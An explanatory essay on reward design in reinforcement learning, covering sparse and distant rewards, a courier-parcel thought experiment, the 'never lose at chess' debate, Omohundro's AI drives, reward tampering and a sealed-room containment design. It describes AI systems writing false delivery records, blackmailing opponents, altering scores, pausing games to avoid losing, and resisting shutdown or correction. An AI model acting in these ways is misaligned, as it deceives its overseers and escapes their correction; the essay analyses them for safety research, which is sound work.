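# Optimising hard for a sparse, distant goal with unclear bounds: why broad strategies can win, and how to specify tasks against them

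## Rewards, strategies and optimisation pressure

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The designer supplies a way of giving results a numerical score, rather than showing the program the right moves, and a training process adjusts the program until it scores well. The method suits tasks whose results are easy to check but whose solutions are hard to write down. However, a score for the result alone does not measure how the program achieved it, and a program that can act widely may use means its designer never thought of as part of the task. For example, a system whose only instruction is never to lose at chess can comply by never playing. How serious this problem is depends on several conditions, which discussions of the subject often treat as one.

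Suppose a courier firm puts a program in charge of one parcel. The program can plan routes, book drivers, send messages to anyone, and read and edit the firm's tracking record. The firm scores the program only on the record's "delivered" entry, which is either yes or no. The program gets 1 point and the job ends when the entry changes to yes, or it gets 0 if the entry is still no at the end of the day.

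### Policy, episode, reward and return

Reinforcement learning researchers call the program an agent, and everything it deals with (roads, drivers, the addressee, the record) its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, such as booking a driver, and receives a reward, a single number. An episode is one attempt from start to scoring, here one day with one parcel. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning defines it as a mapping from states to probabilities of actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. In current systems a neural network usually computes those probabilities, so training the program means changing the numbers inside the network.

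Training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and usually gives later ones less weight:

G = r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + ...

Here r1 is the next reward, r2 the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer picks. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, a reward far in the future counts almost as much as an immediate one.

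Suppose the parcel arrives at the tenth step. The first nine rewards are zero and the tenth is 1, so G = γ⁹. With γ = 0.9 the return is about 0.39, and a delivery at the thirtieth step would bring only about 0.05. With γ = 1 both deliveries are worth 1, so arriving sooner does not raise the return. The textbook sets a version of this problem as an exercise, in which a robot earns 1 point for escaping a maze and nothing otherwise, without discounting, and does not get better at escaping. The reader has to decide whether the designer has really communicated what the robot should achieve. A designer who cares about time has to make the return depend on it, through a γ below 1 or a small penalty for every step.

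### Sparse, distant and loosely bounded

The parcel task has three properties that are easy to confuse. Its reward is sparse, because at most one of the situations the program passes through in a day earns anything. A dense reward would score every step or output. The reward is also distant, because the program receives the point many actions after the choices that earned it. Finally, the task is loosely bounded, because the firm has never stated which actions, knowledge and parts of the world it includes, or how much time it covers.

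Small changes to the job can isolate each property. Suppose the program works at a conveyor belt with two buttons, "hold" and "pass", and gets a point as soon as it holds the one parcel in a thousand that has the right address. The reward is sparse because nearly every situation earns nothing, but the point comes immediately after the press that earned it, and the two buttons clearly bound the task. Now suppose the program steers a van through a fixed map of streets, and the firm grades every turn but sends each grade a week later. That reward is distant but not sparse, and the map bounds the task. Finally, suppose the parcel has a location tag, and the firm rewards the program every minute according to how much closer the tag's reading has moved to the address. This reward is dense and immediate, but the firm hasn't specified which means are allowed, so the program might alter the tag's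 reading or persuade a stranger to carry the parcel.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction between sparse and delayed rewards and notes that the literature often confuses them. When rewards are delayed, actions may affect outcomes all the time, only later, whereas when rewards are sparse, outcomes hardly vary with the agent's actions except in rare instances. The two are easy to confuse because they coincide in the simplest case, where the only reward comes at the final step T. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) measures how far apart an action and the reward it influences can be, and in this case that distance is T for every policy.

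Delay can also misdirect credit, because most methods for assigning credit to actions rely on recency. According to the survey, training can therefore strengthen whatever happened shortly before the score. For example, a phone call in the morning may have secured the delivery, but a pointless detour in the afternoon gets the credit.

Counting the unrewarded steps, meanwhile, is a poor guide to how hard a sparse task is to learn, as *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues. Suppose the firm adds 1 point at every step of a day that always lasts 100 steps. No step now goes unrewarded, but every policy's return has risen by the same amount, and the scores carry no new information about delivery. If the day ends on delivery, the gift even does damage: delivering at step 40 brings 41 points and never delivering brings 100. The survey measures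 sparsity by information instead. A task is ε-information-sparse if

max over π of E[ D_KL( P(Z | s, a) ‖ P(Z | s) ) ] ≤ ε

where Z is the return, s the state, a the action, and D_KL a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In words: even under the most informative policy, learning which action the agent took shifts the forecast of its return by no more than ε on average. In the parcel task, knowing that a van turned left at nine in the morning says next to nothing about "delivered: yes". Such tasks still cause trouble. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a proposal for a new training method, describes sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge, above all in control over long periods.

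Rewards range from sparse to dense. The discussion under the forum post *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* describes a machine that is learning to move. At first, it might be rewarded only for reaching position 100 along a line. Training often fails when the goal is so distant, so designers add a reward for any forward speed. They can keep adding rewards until every possible output has its own informative score. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, start near the dense end because they are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, and each prediction is graded.

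### Narrow and broad strategies

A day can go many different ways and still end in "delivered: yes". The survey calls the number of histories that lead to the same outcome the breadth of a task. It notes that great breadth often doesn't hinder good control, because it makes success easier to achieve. Breadth is more of a concern for the firm, which does not value all those histories equally.

A narrow strategy scores well while staying within the intended task, as when the program picks a sensible route, books a driver and checks that the addressee is at home. A broad strategy scores well by acting on something outside the task. For example, the program could change the delivery address to the depot where the parcel already is, persuade a clerk to sign for it, or write "yes" into the tracking record.

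"Broad" describes where a strategy acts, not whether it does harm. If the program notices that a lift in the addressee's building is out of order and alerts the caretaker, it acts on something well outside parcel delivery, and everyone benefits. Driving past a school at twice the speed limit to deliver a parcel is a narrow strategy, but a dangerous one. Reward hacking is scoring well in ways that the designer did not intend and would reject, so it overlaps with broad strategy but is not the same thing. Experiments have found current language models doing it, sometimes by narrow means and sometimes by broad ones.

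The reward leaves the means unspecified partly by design. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, it should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and knowledge about how to achieve it belongs elsewhere, for instance in the initial policy. This is sound advice for a board game, where the rules already determine the possible moves, but the parcel program has no such rules.

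The textbook also places the computation of the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Strictly speaking, the parcel task meets this condition, since the program cannot alter the firm's rule that a yes earns 1 point, but the program can still write the yes itself.

### Where optimisation pressure comes from

Whether a program ends up with any of these strategies depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a search or training process selects for higher reward. This pressure has several sources.

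Reinforcement learning applies optimisation pressure by repetition. The program runs through many episodes, and the training method raises the probability of actions that were associated with high returns and lowers the probability of the rest. The pressure grows with the number of episodes and the size of the adjustments. A strategy that never occurs in training cannot be reinforced, however well it would have scored.

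Sampling needs no change to the policy. The firm runs the same day many times in simulation, scores every attempt and uses the best. Suppose the program edits the tracking record in one attempt out of a thousand. In a thousand independent runs, the chance that at least one contains the edit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The edit is used only if it also scores highest. With γ = 0.9 it does, because a false entry at the first step returns 1, while an honest delivery at the tenth returns 0.39. Without discounting, the two would tie and the choice between them would be random.

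In explicit planning, the program has a model of how the world responds to actions. It uses the model to predict the results of many sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence with the highest predicted score. Here the pressure rises with the number and length of the sequences and with the accuracy of the model. A planner can find a strategy that never occurred in any episode, provided its model covers the relevant part of the world. If the model includes roads and vans but not the tracking software, no amount of planning will produce the false entry.

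Developers can combine all of these. They may train a network by reinforcement learning, let it plan at length before it acts, and then keep the best of several attempts.

### Training pressure and prompted goals

A firm today would probably connect a trained language model to its booking and messaging software, rather than train a parcel program from scratch, and type "Get this parcel delivered today." That text, the prompt, is an input to the policy. It directs what the policy does on this occasion without changing the policy itself, and it requires no reward. Training pressure changes the network, and those changes remain when the prompt changes.

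If the model then writes a false "yes" into the record, the cause could be its training or its prompt. Earlier training that scored only results, even on quite different tasks, may have made such shortcuts habitual. Or the model may have no such habit and be following a badly worded instruction literally. A more careful prompt could fix the problem in the second case but might do little in the first. Experimenters who only prompt a model and record its behaviour can't distinguish the two causes unless they also know, or vary, how the model was trained.

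Dense training does not rule out broad behaviour under a prompt either. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* argues that a model graded on every prediction has little room to develop intermediate steps toward some further goal, but this concerns only what training builds into the model. A commenter objected that a model able to imitate human conversation could produce real plans as fast as ten clever people talking at a thousand times normal speed, and that a prompt could direct this planning at a destructive aim. The reply in the post's defence accepted this and said that even a purely predictive model might be only a few steps from an accident.

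People disagree about whether a prompted system "wants" the parcel delivered. The forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that nobody can coherently imagine an AI that succeeds at long tasks without having more wants, judged by its behaviour alone, or that such an AI would at least be extremely surprising. One commenter thought this inference was wrong. Another argued that wanting comes in degrees, and that language models do want things when they have suitable training, a suitable prompt and software that lets them act repeatedly. For the parcel program, the practical questions are whether it keeps finding new routes when a road closes and whether it stops when the firm withdraws the instruction. A program could do both, so it could be persistent without keeping the goal permanently.

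### The claim under examination

The claim is that a broad strategy may well score best, and that stronger pressure makes the system more likely to adopt it, if three conditions all hold. First, the system has wide reach, so its actions can affect people, machines and records well beyond the intended task. Second, training, sampling or planning puts it under high pressure to score well. Third, the score does not separate good means from bad, so a false entry scores as well as an honest delivery, or better. The program with two buttons fails the first condition because it has nowhere else to act. A program under weak pressure may settle for the first decent route. A score that deducted heavily for false entries would make this particular shortcut a losing one, provided the firm could detect them. Sparse and distant rewards are not separate conditions, but they matter because a score based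 only on the final result will seldom separate good means from bad. The altered location tag shows that a dense score can fail in the same way.

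## The chess example

The argument about never losing at chess comes from the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a forum post published on 24 November 2023 by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models showed little sign of wanting anything and asked when the forecasters of goal-driven AI would change their minds.

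### What Soares means by wanting

Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition leaves open whether the AI feels anything. Nobody would say that a kitchen blender wants to blend apples, to use his example. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals, even if they had no idea how it worked inside.

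Soares links this kind of wanting to success at long real-world tasks because such tasks involve repeated surprises. A system that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to the same target, which is the behaviour he calls wanting. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a system may be good at working out what would achieve X without wanting X.

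Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system ends up pursuing need not be the one it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. In the ancestral environment, pursuing those things led to many descendants. The invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming at descendants as such. Similarly, a system trained to win at chess might end up pursuing several things that were merely correlated with winning. Soares warns that once the system is good at getting around obstacles, anyone who tries to shut it down is another obstacle to get around.

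A later reviewer of Soares's post found all this correct but obvious, and voted against counting it among the forum's best posts of the year. The reviewer also made a useful point for the chess case, that "finds unconventional solutions" and "engages in reward hacking" can be flattering and unflattering descriptions of the same ability. The reviewer thought that an AI, like a person, could want a distant result but also want to act with integrity, and that integrity could win when the two conflict. Such an AI might see a broad strategy and choose not to use it.

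### The overturned board

Soares gave chess as a partial exception to his remark that current AI wanted little. A good chess program steers the board towards checkmate however the opponent moves, as though checkmate were its goal. He counted this as a limited form of wanting, different only in degree from the kind that long projects would need.

One commenter found the example strange because the program does nothing to stop you from flipping the board, swapping some pieces mid-game or refusing to make its moves for it. It plans very well without representing the game as something happening in the real world. The commenter argued that if the program counts as wanting to win, then we can't use wanting in Soares's sense to predict how an AI will behave in the world, and nobody need worry about it. If the program doesn't count, the commenter said, then an AI can plan far ahead without wanting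 anything.

Much depends on which obstacles the definition includes. A chess program can observe and answer its opponent's moves, but not a hand sweeping the pieces off the table. Such a program may consist of little more than a neural network that takes in a position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. At each turn the program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. A program built this way, with no look-ahead, has reached grandmaster level in fast games against people. But it can only take in chess positions and choose legal moves, so it can't detect that the pieces have been swept away or put them back.

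The reply to the dilemma, apparently by Ross Nordby, who posts as porby, starts from these limits. A chess program's training bounds what it can know and what it can learn to value. The reply expresses doubt that any amount of optimisation would make a program with such inputs and outputs aware of its situation, because turning positions into moves doesn't reward that awareness. The program does want to win in the behavioural sense, but only within the space in which it operates. The reply thus accepts the first half of the dilemma but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. Knowing what a system wants does tell us something about its behaviour in the world, provided we also know how much of the world it can observe and affect.

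Another comment in the discussion made a similar point about calculators. One can describe a calculator as an agent that prefers correct sums, but it isn't useful to describe it as having preferences about anything outside the calculation. If someone builds the calculator into a larger machine that pursues a goal in the world, the calculator is still a tool, but the machine as a whole is not.

### A general model that must never lose

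The second half of the reply keeps chess but replaces the program with a hypothetical strong predictor, trained on all of humanity's data, in text, pictures and other forms, and able to output any string of characters. This predictor is then put under extreme optimisation pressure never to lose at chess. Its model of the world includes the tables where chess is played, the players, the officials and the computers that store the results. Its "moves" can include a letter to the opponent or a command to a computer. "It has the ability to route through the world," the commenter wrote, and under extreme optimisation it would probably do so.

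Knowing about chess does not by itself make a predictor try to win. Nicholas Carlini, who tested a language model on written records of chess games, gave it a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. A player who wanted to win would develop the other pieces and punish the mistake. The model brought out its own king, one of the worst replies available. According to Carlini, the model was continuing the text in the most likely way, and people who open like that are usually not playing seriously. Most published games are of high quality, so the most likely continuation is usually a good move, but not always. In the thought experiment, then, the aim of never losing has to come from the later optimisation.

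The general model differs from the chess program in several ways. It has far more knowledge, can produce far more kinds of output, is under extreme pressure, and has the target "never lose" instead of "win". If it behaves worse, any of these differences might be responsible. The freedom to output any string matters only if something acts on the string. If the surrounding software extracts a legal move from the output and discards everything else, a threatening letter to the opponent never gets sent, and the model can do no more to the world than the chess program could, regardless of its knowledge.

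### The answers it drew

The commenter who had raised the overturned board was not convinced, and replied that the argument amounted to saying that an AI built in this particular way would be dangerous, so people should not build it that way. The example's author had already partly agreed, remarking that the problem is relatively easy to avoid by moving the optimisation to a different place, though targets with unclear bounds remained worrying.

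Another answer was that the training described would probably be harmless. Unless "extreme optimization pressure" meant deliberately teaching the model to threaten opponents or seek out extra games, the result would be GPT-5, then a future model, that was also very good at chess. This prediction is sound for the usual kind of chess training, in which every episode begins with a board and the model can affect only the moves. Training cannot reinforce writing a letter to the opponent there, because the model never writes one or the letter has no effect. The prediction is weaker if the model can act on other things during training, because it could then learn to threaten opponents without being deliberately taught. A threat would only have to occur once by chance and earn the reward. In later experiments, some language models told to beat a chess engine tampered with the game, although they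 had not been deliberately taught to do so.

The example's author then conceded that it was "poorly specified" and that, taken literally, it might well produce an AI that refuses to play chess rather than one that consumes the world. The author had meant to choose a sparse, distant reward that puts little constraint on the strategies that could develop, and then to optimise for it as hard as possible.

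Another commenter agreed that the system would refuse to play almost at once, and explained how hard this would be to prevent. It would turn down a billion dollars to play, because it values not losing more, and would thank anyone who threatened to destroy it, because a destroyed system cannot lose a game. The commenter linked this to a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to end their own episode early if the reward is badly designed or the environment is too hard. In a well-known case, a program written by the programmer Tom7 learned to avoid losing at Tetris, a game in which falling blocks pile up until the player loses, by pausing the game.

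The author kept a narrower claim. Moderate optimisation might well improve the model's chess, but for a system with such wide abilities, better chess is not the most reliable way to avoid losing, and the author expected optimisation to find more reliable ways in the limit. Refusing to play supports this claim because it is one of those ways. It does not support the more alarming suggestion that the system would act on the world, because the simplest way to avoid losing here is to do nothing.

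### Five strategies under three targets

Comparing "never lose" with other targets makes it clearer how much of the danger comes from those words. Suppose a general system has 100 games on its calendar. It can also decline invitations, choose its opponents, send messages, and write to the file in which the organisers record results. It has five strategies: play better chess, refuse to play, pick weak opponents, alter the recorded score, or coerce the opponent. The numbers below are only illustrative, but they show why the strategies rank as they do.

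Take "never lose" first, and let the score be 1 if the file shows no loss at the end and 0 if it shows any. If the system loses each game with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n games without a loss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose it now loses one game in a hundred. Its chance of a clean record over 100 games is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Playing much better chess, with one loss in a thousand, raises this to 90 per cent. Playing only beginners, with one loss in ten thousand, raises it to 99 per cent. Refusing to play sets n to zero, which makes the chance 100 per cent whatever p is. A very weak player can meet the target this way as well as a world champion can. Better chess could guarantee a clean record only if p were exactly zero.

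Coercion can also take the form of blackmail. In another forum discussion, a commenter imagined a program that asks a grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. He realises that the program could expose his affair, so he loses on purpose. Suppose such threats always work, except that one opponent in 2,000 reports the threat and wins by forfeit. The chance of a clean record is then 95 per cent. Finally, suppose the system plays no better than before but deletes its losses from the file, with one chance in 200 that an organiser notices and restores them. The chance of a clean record is then at least 99.5 per cent.

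The organisers could count every missed game as a loss. Refusing to play would then drop from first place to last, but altering the score would move up to first, and playing better chess would rise only from fifth to fourth. They could also forbid weak opponents and guard the file, but each rule would remove just one strategy they had thought of.

Under "win as many games as possible", the score is the number of wins recorded in, say, a ten-hour day. Refusing to play, the harmless strategy at the top of the first ranking, now scores zero. If a serious game takes an hour and the system wins 60 per cent of them, it scores six. Better chess might raise that to nine, and perfect chess to at most ten. Beginners lose in ten minutes, so the system can play 60 games against them and, at a 99 per cent success rate, win about 59. If it threatens opponents so that they resign after one minute, it can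 win 600. If it writes directly to the file, it can record a million wins. The harmful strategies from the first ranking are therefore still available, with much larger rewards. The system also has reasons to keep running, get more computers and find more people to play, none of which helped with "never lose".

The last target is "choose the best legal move in this position". A strong chess engine rates each answer from 0 to 100, where 100 means that no legal move is better. Refusing to answer scores 0. Choosing a weak opponent or threatening one gains nothing, because the system is given the position and the engine rates the move before any opponent replies. The system can then raise its score only by choosing a better move or by altering the score, which requires access to the engine or the file with its ratings.

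| Strategy | "Never lose": chance of a clean record | "Win as many games as possible": recorded wins in a day | "Choose the best legal move in this position": rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play better | 90% (5th) | 9 (4th) | up to 100 (1st if the ratings are out of reach) |
| Refuse to play | 100% (1st) | 0 (5th) | 0 (last) |
| Choose weak opponents | 99% (3rd) | 59 (3rd) | no gain |
| Alter the score | at least 99.5% (2nd) | a million or more (1st) | 100 if the system can reach the ratings, otherwise no gain |
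| Coerce the opponent | 95% (4th) | 600 (2nd) | no gain |

Other assumptions would reorder the middle places in the first two columns, but they would not easily put better chess at the top of either. Better chess is limited by how many games people will play and how long each one takes, and the other strategies avoid those limits. The third target ties the score to something that only a chess move can change, unless the system can reach the scorer. Even then, an altered rating can at most equal the score from perfect play, whereas under the second target it can exceed that score, up to the largest number the file can store.

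The third target keeps its advantage only if training credits each move with its own rating alone. If a move also earned credit for the ratings of later moves, the system would gain by steering towards positions with an obvious best move, or with only one legal move. The target also requires a way to judge which move is best. Chess engines can do this, but there is no equivalent for a task that nobody yet knows how to do well.

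### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had used a harmless-looking chess player for a similar purpose fifteen years earlier. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His opening example is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

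Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues for self-preservation with a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are turned off, then you should try to stay on. The same reasoning produces the other drives. Resources help with chess, so the robot should get more of them. A new goal would mean less chess, so it should resist a change of goal. Copies can play more games, so it should copy itself. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and that a system with many copies does best to spread them out so that no single accident destroys them all.

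These steps depend on the target as much as the five strategies did. They work for "play good chess" and "win as many games as possible", because a robot that is off can do neither. They fail for "never lose", because a robot can't lose while it is off. Omohundro allows for such exceptions, which he calls "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, but he considers them irrelevant to most real systems. However, "never lose" looks like an ordinary instruction, and a designer could easily choose it without noticing that it is one of the exceptions.

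Omohundro also anticipated that the robot could alter its score, in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008. He supposes that the robot keeps a register of the games it has won. If its goal is to make that register as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number. He compares this to laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. His remedy is to define the goal by what the designer wants to happen in the world, so that a false entry in the register achieves nothing.

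The remedy shows how Omohundro's argument differs from the one in the 2023 comments. He starts with a system that already has a goal and acts in the world to achieve it. He says in the talk that he does not care what the goal is, or whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. A designer who can write the goal directly into such a system can specify "games won" rather than "number in the register". In the 2023 example, nobody writes a goal into the system, and training gives the same reward for winning a hundred games as for entering a hundred false wins.

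His starting point also explains some of the resistance to his argument. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a critical piece from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, takes him to mean that people should fear even simple chess algorithms. That reading leaves out his condition that the systems be sufficiently powerful. He invited it, though, by telling his audience that the argument covered all the systems discussed at their conference, once those systems had learned and improved themselves enough. An ordinary chess program does not meet his starting assumption. It has no representation of being switched off and no action that would prevent it, so his argument about staying on does not apply to it.

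The 2023 example is about what a predictor with no goal of its own would become under extreme pressure. It might pursue "never lose" everywhere, as Omohundro's robot pursues chess. It might acquire only excellent chess habits, as the sceptical commenter expected, or a mixture of related wants, as Soares predicted. Omohundro's reasoning about staying switched on and gathering resources would apply fully to the first system, hardly at all to the second, and to the third only as far as doing so served its particular wants.

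## The bounds of a task and how they are drawn

The author of the chess example remained worried about targets with unclear bounds. Comparing three sets of strategies makes that phrase more precise. For the courier firm's parcel program, the intended strategies (I) are those the firm would accept if it saw everything the program did. The available strategies (A) are those the program can carry out with its tools and abilities. The detectable strategies (D) are the unintended ones that the scorer can tell apart from honest work and scores lower. The dangerous strategies are then

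A \ (I ∪ D)

or everything the program can do, minus what the firm intends and what the scorer catches. A task has ill-defined bounds if anything is left over.

| What the program does | Intended | Available | Scores lower than an honest delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a driver, who delivers the parcel | yes | yes | no |
| Leaves the parcel at the depot and the entry at "no" | no | yes | yes |
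| Writes "yes" into the record without delivering | no | yes | no |
| Changes the firm's rule for awarding points | no | no | no |

Only the false entry is dangerous here. Changing the rule would be rewarded at least as much, but the program has no access to the rule. If a technician later gave the program that access for another purpose, the task would become more dangerous even though its wording stayed the same.

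Nobody has a full list of the intended strategies. The firm could judge most cases if it saw them, but it won't have thought of them in advance. Whether a score is low enough to deter a strategy also depends on what honest work can score that day. Suppose the addressee has moved abroad, so that every honest strategy scores 0. If a false entry scores 1 when missed and 0 when caught, and the firm catches it nine times in ten, its expected score is 0.1, the highest available.

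### Actions and the paused Tetris game

The boundary on actions is open when the system can do things that the designer never thought of as moves in the task. Pausing was such an action for the Tetris program mentioned in the chess discussion as an example of not losing. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes how the program worked. Nobody had told it to avoid losing.

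Murphy, called Tom7 in that discussion, wanted one simple method for playing many games on an old Nintendo console. His software takes a short recording of a person playing and looks for places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the values generally go up. These might hold the score, the level number or the character's position. It counts increases in these values as progress. The software then plays on a simulated console, where it can save the game and return to that point. At each turn it tries about 40 short sequences of button presses, tests each against a range of possible continuations, and keeps the best.

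The sequences come from the recording. In Tetris a person has to press Start to get through the menus, so Start became one of the program's building blocks. The same button pauses the game during play. The program stacked pieces worse than random play would, perhaps because each placed piece earns a few points, and it never completed a line. It paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it and did not resume.

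The episode is therefore weaker evidence about the instruction "never lose" than the chess discussion suggested. The program had a rough measure of progress, a search that could predict the end of the game, and a button that prevented it. It didn't need to understand Tetris or train for long.

Pausing with the Start button was also useful in another game, Bubble Bobble. On its last life, the program paused for about a thousand frames until one of the continuations it was trying looked good, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy suspects that pausing looked like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. He was reluctant to ban the Start button and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, so that it could wait for a better continuation without pausing.

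### Observations and the evolved radio

A task is open in what the system can know or observe when the system can receive information or physical influences that the designer did not mean it to use. The parcel program would be open in this way if it could read the addressee's private messages. A system can exploit such an influence without understanding it, as an experiment with a few transistors showed.

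In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a circuit that did without them. He used a board with ten transistors and a grid of switches that a computer could set in different patterns. An evolutionary algorithm tried out patterns on the physical board, kept the higher-scoring ones, and recombined and varied them. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and the score was

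a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k a constant. The formula favours strong, steady signals near the target. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was only noise, because evolution never got started in earlier trials that rewarded only oscillation.

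Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within one per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The tracks on the printed circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough to pass for oscillation during the two-millisecond measurement.

The experimenters had anticipated one kind of outside signal, the 50-cycle-per-second hum of British mains electricity, so they gave no credit for frequencies at or below 60 cycles per second. This let the scoring detect mains hum but not the computers' signals.

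Other circuits depended on the laboratory in even less obvious ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because it gave them an electrical path to ground. Others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. None of these circuits had a model of the laboratory, but the algorithm tested them in a real room, so anything there that raised the score could become part of the solution.

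A computer simulation would have closed this boundary, because a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that the experimenter has programmed in. However, the genuine oscillators also failed to oscillate when the researchers simulated them, so they too relied on physical details that the simulation left out. Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio because they were interested in how evolution produces new senses, and the circuit worked as a sensor even though it was useless as an oscillator.

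### Duration and changes to future inputs

A task's duration is open when an action can earn reward through later effects that the designer considers outside the current job. Suppose a news service scores a program on how well it predicts which articles users will click. The program can raise its score by getting better at predicting its present users, or by driving some of them away and changing the interests of the others until those who remain are easy to predict.

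*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this second possibility, in which a program's behaviour changes the kind of inputs it later receives. Such changes can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its future data by preventing crashes. The news service would object because it asked for accurate predictions and had only one way of achieving them in mind.

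The researchers call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if the learner would not come to exploit it even with unlimited training. They tested whether a change in the training method could reveal a hidden incentive while the scoring stayed the same. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount rate γ to 0, so only the immediate reward should count and the agent should defect.

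With ordinary training it nearly always did. With population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many agents learned to cooperate. A learner that had cooperated earlier was receiving the benefits when it was judged at the end of an interval, so it was more likely to be copied. Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, apparently because an agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated before. Setting γ = 0, which tells the learner to ignore the future, did not reliably prevent cooperation even without a population. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs with this setting.

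As a remedy, the researchers rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's cooperation went to a successor. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most of the small tests, although it remained as high as 20 per cent in one setting. The remedy did not work in a larger simulation of a news service. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result is little guide to how often real news services change their users, but it does show that a new training method can strengthen the effect even when the score is unchanged. The additional change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent, so a test on weak learners would have missed it.

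### The scorer and reward tampering

The boundary around the scorer is open when the system can change the rule that computes its reward, or the information the rule uses. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call both of these reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The parcel program tampers with the information when it writes a false "yes", and it would tamper with the rule if it could rewrite how the firm awards points. Picking weak chess opponents is neither, because it exploits a badly chosen rule without interfering with the scoring.

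Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At every step the reward is

θ_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r · (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, so θ_d should be +1 and θ_r should be −1, but the values start out reversed by mistake. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the values. Two other squares let the agent flip the values itself. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, so the agent can earn at most 1 point per step with the intended values. With both values at +1, it can earn 3 points per step by pushing everything into the goal area. An ideal agent that maximises the reward it receives will therefore set both values to +1 and collect everything.

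One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by the rule in force when it makes them. A future change to the rule then cannot make a plan look better. But such an agent, like Omohundro's chess robot, has a reason to prevent any rule change it foresees, even if the present rule is wrong. In the grid, this agent avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if the present rule would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to seek or prevent a change, so it lets the user correct the values and gathers the diamond.

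The second design works only if the reward depends solely on the state of the world and the rule has no direct effect on the world. For example, if other people or machines can read the rule, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design also does not deal with false information. A parcel program that scores every plan by today's rule still gives 1 point to a plan that produces a false "yes". The researchers treat this as a separate problem that needs its own design principles.

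### Legal moves and a sealed room

Software that accepts only legal chess moves closes the boundary on actions, but a short list of actions does not bound a task on its own. The cooperating agents had only two actions, and the simulated news program could only choose which article to show at the top, yet both benefited from effects their designers had not wanted. The system that picked moves for a chess engine to rate was safer only because its other boundaries were closed too.

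Where a task needs free text, the designer can restrict the task's duration and surroundings instead. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a program that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The program prints text on a screen, and at each step the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and all remaining steps get a reward of 0. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The program tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only.

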